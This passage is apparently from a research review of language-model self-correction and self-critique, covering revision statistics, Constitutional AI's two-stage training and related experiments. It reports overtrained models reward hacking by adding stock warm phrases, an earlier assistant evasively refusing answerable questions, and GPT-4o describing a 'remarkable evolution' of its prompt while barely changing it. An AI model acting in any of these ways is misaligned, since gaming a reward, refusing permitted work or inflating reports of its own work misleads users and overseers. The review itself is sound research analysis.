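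The formula also helps in judging whether a difference is noise, because only the answers that change matter. Llama's revisions corrected 381 answers and spoiled 44, and chance can't plausibly explain that difference. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31 out of 1,319. If a coin toss had decided each of those 58 changes, a split at least that uneven would occur about 70 percent of the time.

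Negative results need the same caution. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B diagnose its failed answers by filling in a fixed form instead of writing freely. Accuracy on 100 questions was 38 percent with the form and 50 percent without it. The form turned 23 successes into failures and 11 failures into successes. This suggests harm, but the p-value of 0.059 misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

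Some positive results rest on even fewer questions. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a separate critique step raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, from 0 to 6.67 percent, a gain of two problems. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 55.6 to 58.0 percent, a gain of 12 problems. The critique step helped in most of the paper's settings, which is better evidence than either figure alone.

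### Isolating the critique

The basic control is a comparison with an equal number of independent attempts, which Qu and colleagues made for RISE. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this control to debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7 percent of the time. Three copies debating for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0 percent. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent, so debate was a worse use of the extra responses than voting.

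Another control removes the critique but keeps the revision, so the model sees only its draft and a request to improve it. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) defines the critique's contribution as the difference in results between revising with a critique and revising without one. It uses a tiny critic, Qwen3-0.6B, to test whether even a weak critique adds anything to a second pass.

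For writing tasks without a correct answer, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares four versions of the revision step. The reviser receives no critique, the same generic critique every time, a critique written for a different response, or a critique written for the response it is revising. The mismatched critiques have the style and length of real ones but the wrong content. If a scarf description improves as much after a critique of a candle description as after its own critique, the model is responding to being criticised rather than to the advice about the scarf.

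Length and format need controls as well, since a judge may prefer longer answers and a marking program may reject a correct answer for its layout. In Song and colleagues' experiments, 7B and 14B models scored higher after one round of training than the filtered responses they had learned from. The models had learned to write answers in the required format, so strict marking no longer rejected answers that lenient marking accepted, but their mathematics was no better than that of the training data. A researcher can check for format effects by marking answers both ways, and can control for length in judged text by comparing responses of similar length. Training a second model on the same number of unselected drafts in the same format would also help, because any gain the two models share can't come from the selection.

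Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend measuring the quality of the critiques directly in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* In the experiment with the fixed form, this was more informative than the accuracy figures. Zhou found that the model blamed formatting in 96 of its 100 first diagnoses, and such critiques could hardly have improved its reasoning.

### The dispute over reasoning

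The most heated argument about self-correction has been over the use of outside information. Several early papers reported large gains on reasoning problems, but Huang and colleagues showed that some of the methods had used the answer key to decide when to stop correcting. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent with the key, but without it fell to 38.1 percent after one round of self-correction and was 41.8 percent after two. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent with the key and fell to 89.0 percent after two rounds without it.

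An answer key can produce a gain without any useful criticism. For example, a model might get 76 percent right on a test with four options per question, then pick one of the other three options at random whenever the key shows that an answer is wrong. On average, this corrects a third of the remaining 24 percent and raises accuracy to 84 percent. Because of the key, the model also never revises a correct answer, so the harm term in the formula above is zero.

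Instructions can also supply outside information. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them, but the feedback step had it look for missing ones. Madaan and colleagues reported that coverage rose from 44.0 to 67.0 percent. When Huang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8 percent of the concepts in one call. Self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1 percent and took seven calls. At least part of the original gain therefore came from giving the model a requirement that the first prompt had left unclear.

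Kamoi and colleagues turned these objections into a general rule that a test of self-correction must start from the best first answer the model can give with the same information. If the model can search the web when revising, it should also be able to search when first answering. They reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify one name at a time. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, and with training on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000. They identified critique as the bottleneck, since models could usually improve an answer once they had reliable feedback.

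Their criticism extends to the revisions in *Constitutional AI*, because nobody had told the model to avoid harmful content in its first answer. This is a fair objection to calling the result self-correction. It matters less for the method's purpose of producing training data, where a deliberately poor first draft may do no harm.

Later studies found more successes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains both with and without outside resources, though they were steadier with them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without tools, answer keys or human feedback. Self-correction worked best on SAT problems, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6 to 93.6 percent and Mistral Large from 34.6 to 65.0 percent. Revision turned a right answer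 into a wrong one on at most 2.1 percent of SAT problems, compared with up to 13.25 percent on broader tests of reasoning and knowledge. Within one of those broader tests, self-correction helped more on tasks that other language models had rated easier to verify.

Zhang's results are more mixed. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 model settings on GSM8K, in 9 of 26 on a causal reasoning test, and in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On BoolQ, all five wordings of the revision request lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. Zhang also trained a program to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. Using this program, Qwen2.5 7B reached 86.0 percent on BoolQ, compared with 80.8 percent for its first answers and 72.3 percent when it revised every answer. But the program was trained on correct answers, so the process used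 outside information, and Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is now too strong. They can do it on problems they are able to check, and the SAT results are too large and consistent to dismiss. It is less clear whether critique caused the gains. On SAT, the models received only a request to revisit the question and their answer, with no separate critique step, and Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with independent attempts. The large gain for Llama 3.1 8B may also be partly due to a low initial score. Song and colleagues measured 49.3 percent on GSM8K for the base version of that model, answering once with four worked examples in the prompt, which is higher than the 43.0 percent Zhang found after revision.

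### After the critic is gone

Only a study that trains the model can show that a gain remains without the critic. ICRL showed this for mathematics, but the model that learned to delete its harmful text lost most of its safety gain when researchers blocked the delete command.

In Song and colleagues' terms, a loop can have a large gap and a poor update, meaning that filtering improves the outputs a lot but training on them improves the model only slightly. The filtered scarf descriptions might be 82 percent accurate while the model trained on them reaches only 65 percent. Its developers need to report the two figures separately.

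### What is harder for alignment

An independent objective is the hardest requirement to carry over from mathematics. Honesty and harmlessness have no answer key, so researchers can only estimate u, and therefore the gap, from a judge's scores. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual and computational gaps from aesthetic ones, where a model can recognise better work than it can produce but nobody can measure the quality objectively. Many alignment questions involve both fact and judgment. Reviewing a product description for a scratchy scarf, for example, means checking that it names the right fibres and judging whether "luxuriously soft" misleads buyers.

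Noise is also a bigger problem because the most serious failures are rare. Suppose a loop cuts the rate of harmful answers from 2 percent to 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 prompts for each model. With 500 prompts, they would expect ten failures before training and five after, which is weak evidence. More prompts won't help if the judge consistently overlooks one type of harm.

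On open-ended tasks, researchers can run the controls for the critique almost as easily as in mathematics, since mismatched critiques work for any kind of text. The comparison with independent attempts is harder, because nine essays can't be put to a majority vote the way nine numerical answers can. A judge has to choose the best essay, and the comparison then depends on that judge. Open-ended tasks also give a model less reason to leave a good answer alone. In the word game Codenames, where a clue has no single correct form, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored lower as a result.

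Huang and colleagues suggest that models can judge whether a response is inappropriate more reliably than they can find errors in their own reasoning. If so, self-critique could have more room to improve safety than mathematics. The objection from Kamoi and colleagues still applies, because a model that can recognise an inappropriate response might avoid writing it if the first prompt told it to. A study of safety revisions therefore needs a baseline whose first prompt already contains the critic's standards.

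For alignment, a ban on outside information can only mean that nothing new enters during the loop. A model can work out from the rules of arithmetic that an answer is wrong, but it can't work out from logic alone what its designers want. That information has to come from people at some point, through pretraining text, human feedback or written principles. Under the ban, the critic can therefore only apply standards that the model had already learned.

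## Whether self-critique can draw out values the model already has

A model seems unable to learn anything from a critic that can apply only standards the model has already learned. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, describes this problem in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model trains on its own preferences between responses. Young asks why the model would write harmful answers if it knew they were harmful, and why its judgments would be useful if it didn't.

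### The objection

The argument that a closed loop can't improve alignment has four premises:

1. Information about what people want has to come from people.
2. In a closed loop, every draft, critique and score comes from the model and from chance.
3. Processing data can't add information about anything outside the data.
4. A model can become better aligned only by gaining information about what people want.

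The premise about processing is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let W be what people want, M the model, and M′ the same model after training on its own output. If M′ depends on W only through M, then

I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the scarf model has to decide whether buyers would object to calling a 60 percent blend "wool-rich", and everything it has read justifies only 70 percent confidence that they would. A hundred rounds of self-critique could make it answer as if it were certain, but across many such questions it would still be wrong about 30 percent of the time.

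The weak premise is that better alignment requires new information. Alignment concerns what a model does, and a model can have information that it doesn't use. A telephone directory sorted by name lists the owner of every number, but finding the owner of a particular number could take days. Sorting the directory by number makes the search easy without adding information. Similarly, the seller has told the scarf model about the acrylic, but it still writes "pure wool" 40 percent of the time.

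Self-critique in Constitutional AI also relies on some outside input, because people wrote the principles. The principles supply little information in the technical sense, since choosing one text from a thousand candidates conveys at most about ten bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers. But that choice could matter a lot if it determines which of the model's many learned standards the critic applies.

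The objection therefore shows only that self-critique can't reveal what people want if the model has no information about it. When the model does have some, the question is whether self-critique can retrieve and use it.

### Sharpening

One theory is that the unused information is in the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and the response it writes may not be the one to which it assigns the highest overall probability. Suppose the scarf description begins with "Pure" with probability 0.55 and with "Soft" with probability 0.45. After "Pure", the probability is split among several continuations, the most likely of which has probability 0.4. After "Soft", the model continues with "blend of wool and acrylic" with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely option at each step, produces a "Pure" description with an overall probability of 0.22.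 The most likely complete description is "Soft blend of wool and acrylic", with a probability of 0.405.

A model can easily calculate the probability of a given text, but finding the most probable text among all possible ones is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, build their theory on this difference. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a high self-reward, a score that comes from the model alone. The score could be the model's verdict as a judge, but their proofs use the simplest option:

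self-reward(y) = ln old(y)

They analyse two ways of training on it. One draws several responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable, and trains the model to imitate it. In the example, five draws would include the description of the blend about 93 percent of the time. The other way is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which leads to the exponential rule from earlier with the self-reward as the score:

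new(y) = old(y) × exp( ln old(y) / β ) / Z = old(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

When β is 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that both methods produce a sharpened model if the original model is likely enough to give good responses that some appear in the samples. They call this condition coverage. Reinforcement learning can work without it if the algorithm deliberately explores unusual responses.

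These theorems cover only the model's confidence, so the researchers tested whether its most confident responses are also its best. For seven models on six tasks, they drew 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. This often gave higher accuracy than greedy decoding. On MATH, one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, gave noticeably higher probability to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Training some of the models on the selected responses preserved an accuracy gain without repeated sampling.

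That is good evidence that models have unused reasoning ability, but much weaker evidence about alignment, because a text's probability partly reflects how typical it is. If a model was trained on thousands of shop pages that promise pure wool, a false claim of pure wool may be more typical than an accurate description, and sharpening would make the model write the false claim more often.

### A constitution that selects values

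Young offers a different account for values, where there is no correct answer to check against. His latent value hypothesis is that a model learns from its pretraining text what people regard as harmful but makes little use of this knowledge when it writes. On this account, a constitution, the list of principles that guides the model's judgments, leads the model to use the knowledge when it judges. Training on those judgments then leads it to use the knowledge in its ordinary answers too.

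The mathematics treats the model's internal state for a given prompt and response as a list of numbers, h. A direction is another such list, and the product h·v measures how far h points along direction v. Young makes three assumptions:

- The true safety of a response is h·v\* plus random noise, where v\* is the direction of real safety.
- The logarithm of the probability that the model writes the response is h·w plus a constant for the prompt, where w is the direction that guides its writing.
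- When the model compares two responses under constitution c, it tends to prefer the one with the higher h·v_c, where v_c is the direction that the constitution activates.

Under these assumptions, training on the judgments changes the writing direction from w to w + λv_c, where λ = 1/β. This is the exponential rule again, with h·v_c as the score. For small λ, the average safety of the responses changes by approximately

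λ × Cov(h·v_c, h·v\*)

with the covariance taken over the old model's responses. Training helps if the responses that the constitution favours tend to be the safer ones. The same kind of covariance determined the generation-verification gap, so the theorem identifies what has to be true for the loop to work, but can't establish that it is true of any real constitution.

In Young's two-dimensional example, the safety direction v\* is (1, 0), the original writing direction w is (0.1, 0.995), and the direction the constitution activates, v_c, is (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new writing direction is w + v_c = (1.05, 1.305). After rescaling to length 1, its overlap with safety is about 0.63, up from 0.1 for the original direction. If the constitution instead activates (−0.8, 0.6), the overlap falls to −0.40, and the model comes to favour unsafe responses.

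In the same example, sharpening uses w as the judge, because the model rewards its own log-probability, which is h·w apart from the constant. If the internal states vary equally in all directions, the initial gain in safety is proportional to the judge's overlap with v\*, which is 0.1 for the model's own confidence and 0.95 for the constitution. The initial gain is therefore nearly ten times as large with the constitution.

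The difficult part is showing that real constitutions resemble the good one. Young argues that most pretraining text has nothing to do with values, so the direction that guides writing is only slightly about them, whereas a constitution is directly about them. But he assumes that a well-designed constitution activates a direction almost identical to v\*, which is what a sceptic would dispute. He does not model how a constitution's wording selects a direction, and the paper contains no new experiments.

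Self-critique does draw on values the model already has. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusals in 13 chat models, and Young reports that it exists even in base models, before safety training. This supports the idea that pretraining supplies some of the relevant structure. However, adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests too, so it can't simply be knowledge of what is harmful. Young also cites a study by Lee and colleagues that used three sizes of PaLM 2 as judges. Replacing the largest with the middle one lowered alignment quality by 4 percent, and moving to the smallest lowered it by another 11 percent. This is expected if self-critique draws on existing values, but almost any theory in which larger models are better judges would predict it too.

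The hypothesis also implies limits. Young defines encoding quality, ρ, as the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the model's internal state captures. In the simplest case, where a judge picks the safer of two responses, the best possible constitution achieves a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect judge would. If ρ is 0.8, developers can't achieve the remaining fifth of that gain, however many judgments they collect. Self-critique also can't draw out norms missing from the pretraining text, such as those of a small culture or those that arose after training.

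Another problem, which Young acknowledges, is that the theory fails for values that call for a moderate amount of something. A product description, for example, needs enough warnings to be honest but few enough to be readable. A principle that favours more warnings improves a model that gives too few but worsens one that gives too many, so no single direction is always right.

He also argues that harmful constitutions exist, because pretraining text contains antisocial norms as well as good ones. Even a principle that sounds harmless, such as one that recommends being authentic or not preachy, might activate a direction that makes the model less safe. The few bits that people supply matter most here, since the model contains both sets of norms and someone has to choose between them.

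Young states that "alignment" in his theorems means agreement with values found in internet text. Those values overlap with what designers want on widely discussed matters such as insults and weapons, but may differ on less discussed ones. For example, people writing online may be more tolerant than a shop of describing a scratchy scarf as "luxuriously soft".

### A guarantee for repeated self-reward

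Both of these theories cover a single round of training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee for many rounds in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. Their theory replaces the written scores that Yuan and colleagues used with the current model's log-probability, as in sharpening, and each new version of the model supplies the rewards for the next.

The central quantity is the policy condition number:

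κ = the average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most probable response)

A model that always gives its favourite response a probability of 0.5 has a κ of 2, and one that gives it 0.01 has a κ of 100, so a high κ means the model has no clear favourites. Fu and colleagues prove that one round can't reliably fix this. In the worst case, after training on n examples, the model still gives its favourite a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts that is at least on the order of √(κ/n), ignoring some other factors. With κ at 100 and n at 10,000, that share is about 10 percent.

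For T rounds they prove an upper bound on the share of prompts on which the favourite's probability is at most 1 − δ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here κ describes the starting model, c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with each round. The researchers conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

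Their own definitions weaken that conclusion. Because c covers the starting model as well, κ can't be larger than 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so repetition can at most halve the expression in brackets. Suppose the starting model gives its most likely response a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, later versions are no less confident, and n is 10,000. The expression is then 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. Fu and colleagues also cite Yuan and colleagues' experiments as an example of large early gains followed by a plateau, but the second gain in the AlpacaEval scores reported earlier was 5.1 points, nearly as large as the first gain of 5.4.

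A larger problem for alignment is how the guarantee defines success. Suppose the scarf model can give only two responses, one accurate and one false, and β is 1, so that each round squares their probabilities and rescales them. The table shows how the probabilities change for two versions of the model, one that initially favours the accurate response and one that initially favours the false one.

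| Round | Accuracy if the accurate response starts at 60% | Accuracy if it starts at 40% | κ in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 1.04 |

The two models become confident at exactly the same rate, and the theorem applies equally to both. It does not involve human preferences. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and serve to make the model internally consistent. They expect this consistency to improve learning, but their bounds are all on the model's confidence in its own favourite response. Concluding that the model becomes better aligned requires assuming that this response was good to begin with.

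### How deep moral self-correction goes

Experiments on moral self-correction test more directly whether a model has values it can apply on request. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) told models trained with RLHF to avoid harmful outputs such as stereotypes and discrimination, and found strong evidence across three experiments that the models could do so. The ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and typically grew with model size and the amount of RLHF training. The researchers attribute it to the models both following instructions and understanding complex concepts of harm. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that the ability doesn't require such large models.

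This finding fits the idea that an instruction can draw out something the model has learned but doesn't use by default, but it doesn't show where the model learned it. If more RLHF training improves self-correction, some of what the instruction draws out may come from human raters rather than from pretraining, which is the source in Young's hypothesis. The finding also covers only what models do when instructed, not what the same models do without the instruction.

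*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reaches a more negative conclusion. Based on a behavioural test of moral sensitivity and an analysis of the models' internal states, it reports that the models were neither morally sensitive nor able to use outside feedback effectively during self-correction. The two findings are compatible if a model can produce a less biased answer on request without reliably telling a biased answer from an unbiased one. That would undermine self-critique, which depends on telling them apart. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* attributes the method's success to falling uncertainty, which fits sharpening at least as well as it fits a recovery of hidden values.

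*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler kind of self-correction, measuring both how often models tried to correct themselves and how often this improved the answer. The researchers asked models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while pushing their internal activity toward an unrelated topic. The push continued for every token, even while a model was trying to correct itself. Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and started again in 7.4 percent of responses, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Without the push, none of the models restarted in any of 7,892 trials.

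The researchers then tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to restart in the same way. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write example responses containing an off-topic passage, an acknowledgment of the mistake and then a proper answer. They trained Llama only on the acknowledgment and the proper answer, so that it wouldn't learn to drift off topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

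The training still had some value, because more restarts at the same success rate produce more recoveries. If half of all restarts work, going from 2 to 10 restarts per hundred responses raises the number of recoveries from one to five. But the model was no better at correcting itself once it restarted. Telling the 70B model to get back on track had a similar effect. It restarted in 31.7 percent of responses instead of 7.4 percent, and its success rate stayed roughly the same.

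Another experiment in the study suggests why the success rate is hard to change. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue without interference. It tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those attempts succeeded. With the interference still active, it tried in only 2 to 3 percent of cases on a comparable group of prompts, and about half of those attempts succeeded. The off-topic text alone could prompt a correction, but the correction often failed while the cause of the error was still present.

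A critic in a self-critique loop may be in the same position if the tendency that spoiled the draft also affects the revision. The comparison is loose, because artificially pushing a model towards cookery is different from a model lacking honesty. McKenzie and colleagues also caution that they tried only one training recipe, that the interference may have limited the success rate, and that training the model under interference might have worked better. Their result supports counting successful corrections separately from attempts, but it is too narrow to show that training can't teach effective self-correction.

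### Repetition without an outside signal

If self-critique draws out values a model already has, most of the benefit should come in the early rounds. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Each of six models started with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. There were 54 runs, usually limited to 20 versions. In a third of them, the task was to become "better", which was left undefined.

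The models' main values were honesty, clarity and curiosity, which appeared in most runs of every model and were already there in the first version. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than the other models' final prompts. The process therefore seems to have brought out values the models would have professed anyway.

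A model can state values without acting on them, however, so Stroganov also checked whether the revisions improved the answers. For 76 comparisons from the runs that aimed at improvement, he generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new, then had the same model choose between them without being told which was which. He counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer in both orders.

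| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The new prompt won 18 of 76 comparisons and lost 16. Nine of the wins came from the 16 comparisons between a first version and an empty prompt. Later revisions won only 9 of the remaining 60.

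GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, could keep revising without making substantial changes. After Stroganov lifted the limit, one of its runs continued to 101 versions without reaching a stopping point. Its output at version 50 described a "remarkable evolution", but it had kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Enhanced" and "Adaptive" with "Unbounded" and "Dynamic". GPT-5.1 made real changes, but its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers that the earlier versions produced. The two Claude models usually stopped after one or two versions. Across all their runs, they rejected about 70 percent of their own drafts, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o.

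None of the models allowed for the possibility that a new prompt looked better because of a single lucky conversation, and none of the 631 notes on their tests and decisions mentions it. They could have fixed this without outside help by repeating the tests, but that wouldn't show whether a model's idea of "better" matches anyone else's.

The experiment ran each combination of model and task three times and changed only the prompts, so it can't show what repeated training would do. The model under test was also the judge, so GPT-4o's 20 ties mean that GPT-4o couldn't tell the answers apart, though a person might have. Without an outside judge, Stroganov can't tell us how many of the 101 versions one would have accepted.

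## What Constitutional AI and later experiments measured

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used outside judges when they tested Constitutional AI in 2022. Crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier assistant for dodging awkward questions, so it often replied that it couldn't answer and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted a model that would instead decline harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without asking people which answers were less harmful.

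### Two stages of training

The experiment started from models of up to 52 billion parameters that had learned from human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. In the first stage, the researchers gave such a model 182,831 red-team prompts, designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them, and a language model had produced the rest by imitating examples. The model answered each prompt, then critiqued and revised its answer four times, producing about 731,000 revisions.

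Each round used one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Each principle had one instruction for the critique and one for the rewrite. Many dealt with harm in general, while others covered matters such as sexism, crime or suitability for children. The researchers then trained a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The paper's overview describes training on the final revisions, but its method section describes using those from all four rounds.

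In one published example, the first of four rounds of critique and revision removed the harmful advice, and the other three mostly reworded the warning that replaced it. The model was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and it first gave practical tips. Its first critique was that the answer helped with a crime, and the revision replaced the tips with a warning against theft and a suggestion to try food banks. The second critique described that answer as perfect. The third was that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and the last revision left it out.

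The second stage used no critiques. The model from the first stage wrote two answers to each red-team prompt, and a separate feedback model, usually a base model, chose the less harmful one according to a principle from a second set of 16. The labels reflected the feedback model's degree of confidence, so if it gave answer A a probability of 0.3 and answer B a probability of 0.1, the label was 75 percent for A. These labels worked much better than all-or-nothing choices.

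In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its labels then gave each chosen response a probability near 100 percent, so the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 percent. Without that limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

The researchers then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these machine comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They used reinforcement learning against that preference model to produce the final assistant.

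### How much of it was "self"

People supplied a good deal of what went into the process:

- most of the text from which the models first learned language
- the comparisons that taught the starting model to be helpful, and the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons in the final preference model
- 42,496 red-team prompts and 135,296 prompts for helpfulness
- 32 principles, 16 for each stage
- sample critiques, revisions and comparisons that showed the models what to produce
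- the researchers' adjustments along the way, such as rewording principles to discourage answers that sounded too accusatory

Bai and colleagues trained without human labels for which of two answers was less harmful, which, as they claimed, substantially reduced the human labeling needed. But different models usually wrote the critiques, learned from the revisions and compared answers. The word "self" is accurate in the sense that related models supplied the harmlessness labels, but it can misleadingly suggest that one model improved without human help.

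When researchers read a model's answers, dislike their tone and rewrite a principle in the constitution, they add human feedback that is easy to overlook.

### What each judge found

Before replacing human labels with machine ones, Bai and colleagues checked whether models could tell better answers from worse. They wrote 438 pairs of answers and ranked each pair themselves for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger models chose the better answer more often, and reasoning step by step improved their accuracy. The largest came close to the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This suggests that the feedback model's judgments were useful, at least by the standards of the people who also wrote the constitution.

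The researchers scored the revisions with preference models trained only on human feedback. The model trained on harmlessness comparisons and the one trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness gave each successive revision a higher average score. The model trained on helpfulness alone gave the revisions lower scores. The researchers partly intended this drop, because a model trained only on helpfulness should give a higher score to the answer with the shoplifting tips.

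Bai and colleagues warn that preference-model scores become less reliable at high values, which is where the later revisions fall. Scores rose steadily across revisions, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and any later improvement was harder to see. The preference models were also trained on human comparisons from the period when crowdworkers rewarded evasion, so the scores could have favoured vague answers. However, the researchers found that the revised answers were rarely evasive.

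The Constitutional AI paper also tested revision without critique. According to the harmlessness preference model, critiques improved the revisions of small models but made little difference for large ones. The researchers found that some of the 52-billion-parameter model's sampled critiques were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The prompts may have encouraged this. Several told the model to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, and one asked for the strongest argument that it was, so the model had to find fault even with a good answer.

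The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a large model revises just as well without its critique, the critique may reveal little about why it made the revision. So for the largest model, the experiment is better evidence that instructing a model to revise helps than that self-critique does.

The most important judges were crowdworkers, who talked with two models at once and chose the better response at each step. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of comparisons.

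The model trained only on revisions was more harmless than the kind of model it started from, which was trained only to be helpful. It was less harmless than a model trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than either. After the second stage, which trained it using machine comparisons, the constitutional model was significantly more harmless than all three. Critique and revision thus gave the model a better starting point, but it surpassed the model trained on human harmlessness labels only after the second stage.

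The crowdworkers who judged the finished models in that last comparison had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the earlier crowdworkers, whose labels trained the human-feedback model, did not. Training therefore aimed the constitutional model at something closer to the standard used in the test. The result shows that it behaved more as its designers wished, but not that machine labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

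People who had not helped label the constitutional model's harmlessness data preferred its direct answers in conversations they made up themselves, which is good evidence for the policy claim. However, the conversations resembled the training prompts, and Bai and colleagues left robustness against determined attacks to later work.

Another judge was a language model trained to predict how a red-teamer would rate an attack's success, from 0 to 4. It scored 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts held out of training. The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the constitutional models and the model trained on human harmlessness labels became less harmful. Averaging 256 responses per prompt leaves little random noise, but the results cover only 64 prompts. The researchers also caution that different red-teamers may have used the scale differently.

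### Too much training

When reinforcement learning went on too long, the constitutional models became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, an overtrained model rejected the idea and then assured the questioner that they were worthy exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues treat this as reward hacking. The preference model had presumably learned to associate warm language with harmless answers, and training had pushed the policy to add warmth everywhere.

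The researchers noticed the problem by reading the answers. They reworded some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive responses, and they had the feedback model use many principles instead of one. Both changes seemed to help, although the researchers judged the rewording by impression and did not measure its effect.

### Repeating the experiment with a small model

Most researchers can't train a 52-billion-parameter model, so it matters in practice whether the method works on smaller ones. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025; not the Zhang who tracked recovery and harm rates) tried it on Llama 3 8B. Zhang first trained the model to follow instructions, using answers written by GPT-4. Zhang then had the model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful questions, and trained it on about 10,000 of the revisions.

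For the second stage, the model critiqued its own answers, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model from another company, chose the less harmful answer in each of about 5,000 training pairs. Zhang used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model.

On HeX-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71 to 42 percent. Helpfulness also fell, from an average of 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by one point, compared with 0.2 points in the first.

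The trained model also began to end some answers by thanking the user, offering more help and wishing them a great day, over and over. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate.

The drop in attack success is large, but Zhang tested the model only before the first stage and after the second, so the 29 points could have come mostly from the revisions or mostly from GPT-4o's choices. The paper also doesn't identify the judge that decided whether an attack had succeeded.

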